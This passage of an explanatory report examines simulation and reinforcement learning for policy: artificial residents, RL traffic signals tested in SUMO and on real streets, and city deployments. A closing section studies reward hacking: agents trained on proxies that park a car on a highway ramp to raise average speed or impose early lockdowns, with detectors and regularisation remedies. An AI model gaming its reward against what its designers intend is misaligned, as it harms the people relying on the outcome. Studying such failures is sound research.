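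The dates raise a doubt about this match. The team puts the storm's landfall between 31 August and 2 September, but Dorian did not pass the South Carolina coast until about 5 September. The earlier dates were Labor Day weekend, so real people may have changed their routines for the holiday, while the simulated people stayed at home because of the storm. If so, the curves agree for different reasons, and the simulator could be badly wrong about another hurricane.

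The other three experiments have weaker comparisons. In one, residents discussed gun control. Among those who heard only opposing arguments, 89 per cent became more moderate and the other 11 per cent changed sides. It is surprising that nobody held firm. In another, suspending accounts contained inflammatory messages better than cutting the links between users, but the team compared this result only with general findings about how such messages spread.

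In the experiment on green travel, six research teams used messages, posters and public announcements to persuade simulated residents of Beijing to drive less. All six succeeded. The most effective campaign relied heavily on appeals to personal moral standards, which is consistent with earlier research on people. But developers train language models to follow instructions, so the simulated residents may have responded to the posters partly as instructions. The experiment did not test the same posters on real drivers.

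### When the average is right and the people are wrong

A simulated population can have the right average opinion and still be useless for testing a public policy. Suppose the most that bus riders would pay for a trip is $3 on average. If every simulated rider's limit is between $2.90 and $3.10, a fare of $2.80 loses nobody and a fare of $3.20 loses everybody. If real riders' limits are spread evenly between $1 and $5, the lower fare loses 45 per cent of them and the higher fare 55 per cent. The simulator would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of a modest fare increase.

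There is evidence that simulated people vary too little. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with a large US political survey. The averages were often close, but the simulated answers varied less, and they changed with the wording of the prompt and the month the researchers asked. In *OASIS*, simulated users were more likely than people to mark down a comment that others had already marked down. They also drifted further towards extreme views when their language model had no safety training, so a city using such a simulator to study polarisation could get a different answer if it switched models.

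Another difficulty is that a language model may have read about Hurricane Dorian or a well-known experiment during training, and could then reproduce the outcome without being able to predict a new one. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues for the sceptical position in its title.

Defenders have a good reply on both points. Park and colleagues (*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024) based each simulated person on a two-hour interview with a real one. The simulated people matched their counterparts' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. Interviews can therefore restore much of the variety that a short profile leaves out. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) used a language model to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85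 with the real effects overall, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which the model could not have memorised.

These results are impressive and make it hard to dismiss artificial residents as mere repetition. But they mostly concern how people answer surveys. Planners usually need to know what people will do over several years, as prices, habits and other people's choices change.

### Two models and a new road

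A simulator that matches all of a city's records can still wrongly predict the effects of a change the city has never made. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 residents, people drove across a river 50,000 times a day. The town now has 128,000 residents, who make 64,000 crossings a day. It has widened the bridge as it grew, so a crossing has always taken 20 minutes.

In the first model, each resident makes half a crossing a day, however long the trip takes. In the second, residents cross more often when the trip is quicker, making 0.5 × (20 ÷ trip time in minutes) crossings a day each. Both models match every year of the town's history exactly, because the trip has always taken 20 minutes.

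The town is now considering a new road that would raise capacity from 64,000 to 100,000 crossings a day. In both models, the trip takes 20 × (crossings ÷ capacity) minutes.

| | Crossings a day | Minutes per crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Today, in both models | 64,000 | 20 |
| With the new road, first model | 64,000 | 12.8 |
| With the new road, second model | 80,000 | 16 |

If the road must save at least five minutes to be worth building, the town should build it according to the first model but not the second. Another ten years of similar records wouldn't help the town choose between them, nor would more detail about each driver's age and mood. The Lucas critique of tax forecasts is based on the same problem, which a town can test for here with a traffic counter.

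The town needs a time when the trip became slower or faster for some unrelated reason. If repairs cut the bridge's capacity to 36,000, the first model predicts that crossings will stay at 64,000, while the second predicts a fall to 48,000. Counting cars for a few weeks would show which prediction is closer, although people might adapt more over several years. Researchers could test artificial residents the same way. They would choose a road closure that happened after the language model's training ended, and record the simulator's predictions before looking at the counts.

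The RAND institute also built a model for allocating the New York police's patrol cars. It assumed that each call needed one car, but more than 30 per cent of calls brought several. Raising the assumed number of calls could correct for this fairly well while cars were plentiful. After the city cut its patrol force in the late 1970s, however, real delays were much longer than the model predicted. Linda Green built a new version in which a call could wait for several cars at once, checked it against the city's data, and helped to incorporate it into a revised program that RAND distributed to 46 police departments.

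## Traffic signals from the simulator to the street

A city can learn within weeks whether a new traffic signal program shortens queues, and engineers can switch back to the old one if it doesn't. By contrast, it may take decades to learn whether a sea wall is the right height. Signal control should therefore be one of the best-tested public uses of RL. In simulators, RL controllers beat good conventional ones, by roughly 5 to 30 per cent in two of the stronger studies. There is much less evidence from real streets. Of four recent deployments in California and China, only one clearly uses RL.

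### Training a signal in SUMO

Researchers usually train signal controllers in a microscopic simulator, which moves each vehicle separately. A popular free one is SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), where each car's speed depends partly on the gap to the car in front. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) used SUMO to train agents for an imaginary four-way crossing.

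The state lists the number of vehicles in each lane and how long each current green has lasted. The action is the next pair of movements to get a green, such as the two left turns off the main road. The team calculates the reward by adding up the delays of all vehicles approaching the junction, dividing by 300 seconds and making the result negative, so a car that has lost 60 seconds contributes −0.2. Other teams add the state of neighbouring signals, let the agent choose how long a green lasts, or reward the number of vehicles that get through.

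SUMO pauses at each decision while the agent reads the counts and sets the lights. After each simulated hour, PPO adjusts the agent's networks. The team trained each agent for 5,000 simulated hours, using several computers at once. That is more than 200 days of continuous traffic, longer than any city would let an untrained agent control real signals.

On the traffic it was trained on, an agent reduced average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement. Delay fell by 28 to 32 per cent for drivers going straight ahead on the side street and by 11 to 14 per cent for those on the main road. An agent that minimises total delay doesn't always disadvantage drivers on the side street, although it did in the single-crossing example.

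### Better than what?

Kwesiga and colleagues compared their agents with actuated control, which uses detectors to extend a green light while cars keep arriving and end it when no more arrive. They describe actuated control as current practice and optimised its timings for the traffic in each test. Many RL studies use an easier baseline, fixed timing, which follows a preset plan regardless of traffic. A gain over fixed timing is of little interest to a city that already has actuated signals, or an adaptive system such as SCOOT or SCATS that continually adjusts its timings.

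The measured improvement from RL can depend heavily on the baseline. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train a small language model to run signals, then tested it in simulations of five traffic patterns from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. Average travel times were 21 to 44 per cent shorter than with fixed timing, but only 1 to 7 per cent shorter than with MaxPressure.

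MaxPressure is a simple rule that needs no training. It gives the green light to the movement with the highest "pressure", which is the number of cars queuing before the junction minus the number queuing on the road beyond it. If eight cars are waiting to go north and two are queuing on the road ahead of them, the pressure is 6. Seven cars heading east into an empty road have a pressure of 7, so they go first.

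Zou and colleagues also tested five older RL controllers on these networks without first training them there. MaxPressure gave shorter travel times in 24 of the 25 comparisons. When the team trained the older controllers on each test network, they outperformed the traditional methods, so they can learn a particular network well but don't transfer easily to another.

A simulation of a real corridor in Coral Gables, Florida, offers a more useful comparison. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) calibrated the simulator with the city's traffic data and gave each junction its own agent. Average delay was 4.9 to 19.9 per cent lower than with actuated control, depending on the time period. If drivers on such a road lose 60 seconds per mile, RL would save them about 3 to 12 of those seconds. That is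 worth having on a busy road, but it is a smaller reduction than the 40 per cent that a comparison with fixed timing can produce.

### When the traffic changes

A new school or a closed bridge can change where drivers turn, and an agent trained on only one traffic pattern may not handle the change well. To test this, Kwesiga and colleagues trained one agent on a single demand pattern and another on three, then tried both on new patterns. They also measured how much each pattern differed from the others on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

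When the new pattern differed from the single training pattern by 0.22, the one-pattern agent still beat actuated control on most movements, but at a difference of 0.60 it delayed eastbound drivers more than actuated control did. The three-pattern agent beat actuated control on most movements in both tests, and its varied training did not make it noticeably worse on the original pattern.

This is good evidence for training on varied traffic. But one of the three training patterns differed from the hardest test pattern by only 0.35, so the three-pattern agent also had an easier test. A city would need to guess which changes in traffic are likely and train on similar patterns.

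Even the three-pattern agent was slightly worse than actuated control for two left turns off the side street, each used by only 60 vehicles an hour. The team attributes this to the reward being based on total delay, which can give such small flows less priority.

The gains also depend on how busy the road is. Kwesiga and colleagues tested only demand between 50 and 105 per cent of the junction's capacity. On quieter roads, the minimum length of a green largely determines the timing. On badly overloaded roads, most greens run to their maximum length, so all the methods behave much like fixed timing and RL has little to offer.

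### Four mismatches between simulator and street

If trips average 100 seconds in the simulator and 130 on the street, the sim-to-real gap is 30 seconds. One way to reduce the gap is to make the simulator more realistic. In 2021, for example, a team built a detailed traffic model of Lemgo, a medium-sized German town, that included the rules the town's signals must follow. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that when researchers build a system for one site and test it as a whole, it is hard to tell which improvements helped.

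They instead divide the gap between simulator and street into four mismatches: what the agent observes, what happens to its actions, how traffic moves and what counts as a good result. They train agents in the simulator CityFlow and test them in a second simulator, SUMO, which stands in for the street. They first adjust the two simulators until average travel times differ by less than 20 seconds, then add mismatches and measure how much worse the agents perform.

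The team used 10 road networks with 1 to 16 signals, modelled on Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou. It tested 2 RL controllers, 18 methods for reducing the gap and 33 versions of the mismatches in 3,760 runs. This design allows exact measurement, which is rarely possible on a real street, but it covers only the mismatches the team thought to include. Every run also used the same random seed, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

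Real detectors give the agent less accurate and less complete data than the simulator does. They miscount, break down and cover only part of each lane. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors, in which a quarter sent no data and the rest missed 29 per cent of their measurements on average.

Limited detector range can make trips much longer. At one simulated junction in Bullhead City, trips averaged 118 seconds in the training simulator. When the detectors covered only the last 100 metres before the stop line, which is further than most real ones reach, trips averaged 2,333 seconds, or almost 39 minutes, and only 81 vehicles got through in an hour. Adding a network that estimates the true counts from the faulty ones cut the average trip to 127 seconds and raised the number of vehicles to 1,373. MaxPressure averaged 123 seconds with the same short-range detectors.

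The agent's actions may also take effect late. At some junctions, a display counts down to each light change, so a requested green arrives only when the countdown ends. Suppose an agent requests a green for five cars on a side street, and 20 more cars reach the main road during a 60-second countdown. The side street then gets its green at the wrong moment. If the agent decides every ten seconds, it also has six requests pending. This kind of delay caused the largest typical loss of any mismatch in the study. Rules against certain light changes caused much smaller losses.

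Real traffic may move differently from simulated traffic. In the study's snow setting, cars accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6, so a car starting from rest needs about 9 seconds to cover its first 20 metres instead of about 4. A green light just long enough to clear the queue in training would leave cars waiting in a snowstorm.

Finally, the city may want something that the training reward leaves out, such as lower emissions or fewer near-crashes. CityFlow can't calculate emissions, so an agent trained there learns about them only through related quantities such as queues. On every network, the team found that these agents scored worse on the city's assumed goals than agents trained directly on those goals. The goals were also difficult to write down. Gridlock did well on the team's first fairness score because every road was equally blocked.

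### Repairs that work in one place and fail in another

The mismatches in action were the easiest to repair. Two methods predict the traffic at the moment a delayed change takes effect. They greatly reduced the losses, even though they assumed a 20-second countdown and the real one lasted up to 60 seconds. Another agent was trained with the delay but still acted on the current counts, and it improved much less.

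For the other three mismatches, Al Rafi and colleagues found that a method that helps in one case may fail in another. One common method is domain randomisation, which trains the agent in many randomly altered versions of the simulator so that the street will seem like another variation. The table shows its effect at five single junctions under the study's mildest errors in the vehicle counts. The RL controller is a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

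| Junction | RL in training simulator | RL with noisy counts | RL with noisy counts and domain randomisation | MaxPressure with noisy counts | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City | 118 | 369 | 149 | 144 | 183 |
| Hangzhou | 114 | 161 | 199 | 129 | 277 |
| Tempe | 143 | 157 | 167 | 164 | 198 |
| Cologne | 42 | 56 | 55 | 64 | 114 |
| Ingolstadt | 30 | 40 | 108 | 46 | 54 |

(Average travel time in seconds.)

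Domain randomisation corrected RL's poor performance at the Bullhead City junction but made trips more than twice as long at the Ingolstadt junction. Without it, RL beat MaxPressure at three of the five junctions and lost at the other two. RL also beat fixed timing at four of the five, so a study that compared RL only with fixed timing would have made it look better.

Al Rafi and colleagues suggest that estimating what has changed, such as the true number of cars behind a faulty count, usually works better than making the agent insensitive to changes. Their results mostly support this. On the reward mismatch, for example, only one of the three methods improved on doing nothing, and the other two did worse. The successful method estimates the city's goals from the scores of trial runs, but it also keeps the original agent as an option and uses whichever scores best, so it could not have done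 worse than the original agent.

A city would therefore need to test the candidate fixes on its own junctions, or at least in a simulator calibrated to them, rather than choose one from a ranking. It would also need to include a simple rule such as MaxPressure in the test.

### When detectors fail

In the study, a dead detector reports zero cars, so a full lane looks empty. When each detector at the Cologne junction had a 50 per cent chance of being dead, trips averaged 102 seconds under the unrepaired RL controller and at least 213 seconds with each of the six repair methods. The unrepaired result comes from a single run, so part of the difference may be due to which detectors happened to fail.

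MaxPressure is also vulnerable to detector failure. On a Cologne network with three signals, a 5 per cent chance of failure per detector raised its average trip to 1,257 seconds, compared with 144 for the RL controller and 169 for fixed timing. Fixed timing is a poor baseline because it uses no detectors, but for the same reason it still works when they fail. A city that installs a learned controller should therefore keep a fixed plan ready in case the detector data become unreliable.

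### Safety rules and people on foot

A signal controller should enforce the rule that two crossing streams of traffic must not both have a green, rather than rely on a neural network to learn it. Kwesiga and colleagues give their agent only eight actions, each a pair of movements that don't conflict. Every green has a minimum length, and yellow and red intervals must follow it. Both movements on one street have to finish before the other street can start. An action mask, like the one in the Beijing neighbourhood planner, removes any choice that would break these rules.

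The Lemgo team used a separate signal logic unit to enforce the rules. A separate unit is useful even if the agent has a mask, because it can still block an unsafe change when the agent's software fails. However, the agent also needs to learn what the unit will block. In Al Rafi and colleagues' tests, the controller ignored a forbidden request and kept the current green, so an agent that repeated the request could leave the other roads waiting. Replacing the forbidden request with the agent's next-best permitted choice improved the results for every training method they tried.

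These rules prevent conflicting greens, but some permitted sequences may still be less safe than others. The SUMO simulator may not show the difference, because its cars make emergency stops instead of crashing. Al Rafi and colleagues therefore count near-crashes, in which a car would hit the one ahead within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. For example, a car travelling at 12 metres per second, 10 metres behind one travelling at 4 metres per second, counts as a near-crash because it would hit the other car in 1.25 seconds. The measure covers only rear-end conflicts, so it would miss conflicts between turning cars and oncoming traffic.

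It would also miss pedestrians, whom the study leaves for future work. Suppose a pedestrian needs 15 seconds to cross the main road while the side street has a green light, but the two cars on the side street need only 5. An agent rewarded only for vehicles has an incentive to end the green after 5 seconds. A minimum green of 15 seconds would give the pedestrian time to cross safely.

The minimum doesn't limit how long the walker waits at the kerb. To limit that wait, the city could add pedestrians' waiting time to the reward, or set a rule that every movement and crossing gets a green at least once every two minutes. The rule is cruder, but residents can check it with a watch. It would also have guaranteed a green to the side-street driver in the single-crossing example, whatever the discount factor.

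### The junctions that nobody changed

A street trial needs a baseline as much as a simulation does. Suppose average delay falls from 60 seconds to 45 at pilot junctions with new signals, and over the same period falls from 60 to 51 at similar junctions with the old ones, perhaps because schools have closed for the summer. If the city announces a 25 per cent improvement, it credits the new signals with the whole reduction, even though delay also fell without them.

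| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot junctions | 60 s | 45 s | −15 s |
| Similar junctions with old signals | 60 s | 51 s | −9 s |
| Effect of the new signals | | | −6 s |

Delay at the pilot junctions would probably also have fallen to 51 seconds without the new signals. The signals therefore saved 6 seconds, not 15, or about 12 per cent of the delay drivers would otherwise have faced.

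This calculation assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new signals. That assumption can fail if the city chose the pilot junctions after an unusually bad month, since they would probably have improved anyway. It can also fail if the new signals attract drivers from other roads. If 3 of the 9 seconds saved at the untreated junctions came from drivers switching to the pilot route, the fall that would have happened anyway was 6 seconds, and the new signals saved 9.

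A city can avoid some of these problems by alternating the old and new programs at the same junctions, for example switching every week for three months. Weather and holidays would then affect both programs. Few public policies are so easy to turn on and off, but cities rarely seem to report such trials.

### What cities have reported

| Place | Does it use RL? | Reported result | Compared with | Who measured, and for how long |
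|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Anselmo, California (1 junction) | Not stated | About 30% less time in traffic | Before installation | Not stated |
| Haidian, Beijing (13 junctions) | Not stated | Speed up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% | Before installation | Not stated |
| Chaoyang, Beijing (62 junctions) | Not stated | Delay down at least 15% on average at main junctions | Before installation | Evaluator not named; signals introduced from June 2026 |
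| Unnamed Chinese city (10 junctions) | Yes | Average queue 9.3% shorter | Manual control | The developers, for six weeks |

The signal system at the Hub in San Anselmo, the busiest junction in Marin County, went live in August 2025. According to US DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), it tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, runs up to ten traffic simulations a second and selects the best of the permitted signal plans. This seems more like a fast search through simulated outcomes than a policy learned by trial and error, although the system could contain learned parts.

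The US transport department's summary also reports that drivers saved 91 hours in total, but doesn't say over what period. That equals 10 seconds each for about 33,000 drivers, which could be one day's traffic at a busy junction. The summary gives no separate result for pedestrians, so readers can't tell whether they waited less or more.

In Haidian, a "large model" analyzes traffic and queues and generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds, according to the Beijing Daily article *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). The system can lengthen a green by 1 to 15 seconds. It runs 19 junctions, and the reported gains are for 13 of them. The old signals apparently followed the same timings 24 hours a day. Even fixed-time systems usually have different plans for different times of day, so updating the old timings might have achieved part of the improvement.

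The Chaoyang signals get their data from navigation services and roadside video. 北京日报's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) reports that on a round trip along Chaoyang Road outside rush hour, drivers now stop 7 or 8 times instead of 18 or 19. That is a fall of nearly 60 per cent, compared with a fall of 25.2 per cent in the monitoring data for stops on main roads. The larger figure comes from quiet hours, when it is easier to give drivers consecutive green lights.

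The article appeared in late August, after schools had been closed for several weeks. If the monitoring compared those weeks with term time, some of the fall in delay would have happened anyway. A commentary, 新京报's *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), welcomed the system but warned that officers need a plan for taking over when sensors or networks fail. In October, 人民日报's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (2026) still described Beijing's AI signals as a pilot, so the city may still have time to leave some similar junctions unchanged for comparison.

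Traffic-R1, the language model that only narrowly beat MaxPressure in simulation, provides the clearest evidence for RL on real streets. Zou and colleagues first collected 3,000 traffic situations and had human experts approve or correct the choice of signal in each. They then trained the model, rewarding it first for matching the experts' choices and later for shortening queues and waits on a simulated grid of 16 junctions.

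Traffic-R1 now controls the signals at 10 junctions used by more than 55,000 drivers a day. In a six-week test against manual control, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 and the longest from 50.3 to 48.1. These gains are modest, which makes them easier to believe than the larger ones in Beijing and California. But the developers, some of whom work at the technology company PCITECH, measured the gains themselves. Because the test compared the model only with manual control, it doesn't show whether Traffic-R1 would beat well-tuned actuated signals or MaxPressure on the same streets.

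Zou and colleagues say they could not study in detail how often the language model's mistakes might destabilise traffic on a large scale, or ask drivers what they thought. The largest benefit they report is a drop in operators' working time, from more than two hours to a little over half an hour. A city short of traffic engineers might reasonably want the system for that reason alone, provided someone is still available when it fails.

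## A highway merge and a simulated lockdown: optimising the wrong objective

A learned traffic controller can fail when faulty detectors or snow make the street differ from the simulator. It can also fail in a perfectly accurate simulator if its reward leaves out something people want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) produced such failures on purpose by training agents on one reward, the proxy, and evaluating them on another, which they called the true reward. In five of nine cases, larger neural networks did worse on the true reward, usually while doing better on the proxy, a pattern known as reward hacking. In one case, the agent parked a car on a highway ramp because that raised the average speed. In another, it imposed restrictions on a town while few people were visibly ill. The parked car is plainly a failure, but the early restrictions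 may have been a good idea.

### Nine flawed rewards

The team used four simulators. In one, the agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In another, it sets COVID-19 restrictions. In the third, it gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and in the fourth, it flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

The proxies go wrong in three ways. Some give the right things the wrong weights, as the 15-minute-city score does when it counts a tower and a small block equally. Some measure the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of travel time, or a fire engine's response time instead of lives saved. Others have the wrong scope, covering too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

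| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration costs too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes cost too little | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces travel time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Illness costs too little | Weights | No |
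| Pandemic | Political cost is missing | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Jerky movement costs too little | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Shooting carries a penalty | Concept | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces the cost of treatment | Concept | Yes, but not suddenly |

Three of the four wrong concepts did harm, compared with one of the four wrong weightings. Researchers picked the nine cases by hand, so the cases can't show how common each problem is. A "no" in the table refers only to larger networks, so it doesn't guarantee safety. When the team trained the Riverraid agent for longer on the proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

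### The car that never joined the highway

In the merge case, the true reward favoured short trips and the proxy favoured a high average speed. Small networks learned to have their cars join the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop theirs on the ramp. An example with 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp shows why.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
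|---|---|---|
| Speed of 20 highway cars | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 26.7 m/s | 28.6 m/s |

When the ramp car stops, each highway driver saves 10 seconds over a 2.7 km stretch, or 200 seconds in total. But the ramp driver never gets through, so their delay eventually exceeds 200 seconds and total travel time goes up. This is worse than the single-crossing example, where leaving one driver waiting at least kept the total wait as low as possible.

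Stopping the ramp cars raises the average speed only when highway cars greatly outnumber them. If four cars are on the ramp and the highway cars still slow only to 27 m/s, the average speed is 25.8 m/s when the ramp cars merge and 25.0 m/s when they stop, so an agent rewarded for average speed would let them in. A test on a busy ramp could therefore miss a fault in the reward that appears on a quiet one.

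### Why a small trial can miss the problem

Pan and colleagues varied the size of their networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. A city could see good behaviour from a small agent, then replace it with a larger one that leaves a car parked at the merge. The earlier results might not reveal this risk, so the city would need to repeat its tests after every upgrade.

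Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true reward is not enough to detect an agent exploiting the difference between them. The two were positively correlated in most of the cases the team examined, even when the agent was doing this. The correlation was negative only in the merge case.

The team also tested whether a program could detect a bad policy without knowing the true reward. The program, or detector, compares a new policy with a trusted one, a small network that behaves acceptably, and measures how differently they act in the same situations. Each detector's score is how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In the pandemic case, one detector scored 88 per cent and another scored 45 per cent. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. The pandemic case had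 only 13 policies to classify, so even the 88 per cent score is uncertain.

### A town of 1,000 people

The pandemic case comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020), which introduces PandemicSimulator, a tool for testing when a government should tighten or relax its rules. The simulation usually contains 1,000 people, who go to work or school, shop once a week and visit a hair salon once a month. Each hour, people in the same place may meet and infect one another, and some of them ignore the rules. The government sees only imperfect test results and the number of people in hospital. Its restrictions range from stage 0 (none) to stage 4 (the strictest), and each day it can move up or down one stage or stay where it is.

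The reward for each day is:

−0.4 × (critical patients above capacity ÷ capacity) − 0.1 × (stage ÷ 4)^1.5

Another small penalty discourages frequent changes of stage. Because the hospital can treat 10 critical patients, a day at stage 4 carries the same penalty, 0.1, as having 2.5 patients too many. Ten critical patients incur no penalty, and deaths don't appear in the formula. Kompella and colleagues call the way they set the stage penalties "arbitrary" and say real policymakers would need to use real economic costs.

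The team's best hand-written rule moves to stage 4 after ten infections, stays there for 30 days and then reopens gradually. The learned policy did better on every measure the team compared, and it also worked in a simulated town of 10,000. But there is little evidence that the simulator resembles a real epidemic. The researchers adjusted the average spread rate until deaths peaked after about 30 days, as they had in Sweden. They chose 0.03, the highest value they tried. Matching one date does not test whether the simulated effect of closing schools or shops is realistic. The team says that anyone using the simulator for real decisions would have to calibrate it to the specific community.

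Pan and colleagues set up the simulator with characteristics of Austin, Texas, and included a political penalty in the true reward but not in the proxy. Under the proxy, the larger network tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive care use and restrictions low on average. The researchers still rated it lower, because strict rules without visible illness could provoke public unrest.

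Testing more of the population also slightly lowered the true reward but barely changed the proxy. Perhaps better data let the agent detect an outbreak and respond before the public could see the need.

### Inferring values from past lockdowns

Another project reported similar behaviour as a success. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021), co-written by several members of the AI Economist team, modelled the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., each of which chose how strict its restrictions would be, and a federal government that chose how much money to send people. The agents were stricter than real governments at the start of the pandemic and relaxed restrictions sooner. In the simulation, this led to far fewer deaths but higher average unemployment.

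Each government's welfare is a weighted average:

Welfare = α × Health + (1 − α) × Economy

Health falls with deaths, Economy rises with output, and α is the weight on health. The team rescaled both measures so that the loosest possible rules give Health = 0 and Economy = 1, and the strictest give the reverse. They inferred α from governments' actual restrictions, choosing the value that made those restrictions look best, rather than asking anyone what it should be. An invented state with three options shows the idea.

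| Option | Health | Economy | Welfare if α = 0.3 | Welfare if α = 0.5 | Welfare if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser rules | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| What the state did | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Stricter rules | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The state's choice is the best of the three only if α is between about 0.43 and 0.56, so an analyst would conclude that the state valued health and the economy about equally. That conclusion assumes the state knew what each option would do. A governor who acted late because nobody knew how fast the virus was spreading would seem to care little about health. The analyst can therefore mistake a lack of information for a value, and an agent trained on the result will optimise for that value.

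The comparison is demanding in one respect, because it scores past governments' policies using the weights most favourable to them. The agents still raised federal welfare by 4.7 per cent, and welfare improved in 33 of the 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.). But the agents started in March 2020 in a simulator fitted to data from the whole of that year, which no government had at the time.

Spending depended heavily on α. With the inferred weights, the federal agent paid out $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality. When the team quadrupled the weight on health relative to the economy (raising α from 0.5 to 0.8), the agent paid out $4.4 trillion. A finance ministry could hardly use such advice without first deciding how much weight to give health.

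Trott and colleagues tested the simulator on data from early 2021 that they had not used to fit it. It explained 54 per cent of the variation in unemployment and 35 per cent of the variation in deaths. They also varied how strongly infections and unemployment respond to restrictions, and the agents kept their advantage except when the changes were large. They do not endorse using the learned policies in practice.

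### Reward hacking or a disagreement?

There is a reasonable case for including political cost, because a government needs public consent and people who see no reason for a lockdown may ignore it. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out fatigue with restrictions, as a given level of restrictions always has the same effect on infections. If early restrictions use up people's patience, an agent that ignores politics may also wrongly predict how many people will fall ill. Whether they do is a factual question that surveys and movement records could help to answer.

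But political cost can also mean that a government loses votes for doing something that works. An agent that ignores this cost may serve residents better than one that includes it. How much it should count is a question of values, and the researchers made that choice themselves in the benchmark. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the weights it used in the pandemic simulator. The true reward gives political cost a weight of 10, the same as infections, and the level of restrictions a weight of 0.1. A team that chose a political weight of 1 might reach a different verdict on the same lockdown.

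In the diabetes simulator, Pan and colleagues treated health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the view of a patient who struggles to pay. They priced a hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment was safer but more expensive. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. Spending more to keep the patient healthy therefore counts as reward hacking in the first paper but as the intended behaviour in the second.

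One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the people who chose the proxy would reject the result once they saw it. An engineer who chose average speed would surely reject a car parked on the ramp, but a health minister who left out political cost might approve of a short, early lockdown with few patients in intensive care. By that test, the merge is reward hacking, while the early lockdown is mostly a disagreement about what the government should want. A lockdown that continued long after infections had fallen would be a clearer failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes roughly this behaviour in its version of the benchmark, where the agent keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low.

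If the disagreement is about values, a government can ask for several policies instead of one. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a way to learn a set of policies with different trade-offs. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does better on one aim without doing worse on another. The appendix charts at least 140 learned policies, which is more than a cabinet could debate, but ministers could compare five or six and see how much work would be lost for each life saved. This would not help with the ramp, because a Pareto front for average speed and smooth driving would still leave out the driver waiting there.

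### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Average speed looks like a sensible proxy for short trips because the two go together when people drive normally. The correlation breaks down when an agent does something human drivers almost never do, such as stopping on a ramp forever. Laidlaw and colleagues base both a definition of reward hacking and a remedy for it on this observation. They start from a base policy, such as normal human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy does.

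Their remedy is to penalise the agent for spending its time differently from the base policy. They use the occupancy measure, which is roughly the share of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action. The distance between two policies is the square root of:

χ² = sum of (new share² ÷ base share) − 1

Suppose a car on the ramp is normally stationary 1 per cent of the time. The distance is 0.1 if a new policy raises this to 2 per cent, and 8.9 if it raises this to 90 per cent. The agent maximises the proxy minus λ times this distance, where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty.

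The team also proves a guarantee. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and gains are in standard deviations, then:

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × distance] ÷ r

With r = 0.8 and a distance of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain, because the lower bound is −0.125. The guarantee also requires the new policy to avoid anything the base policy never does.

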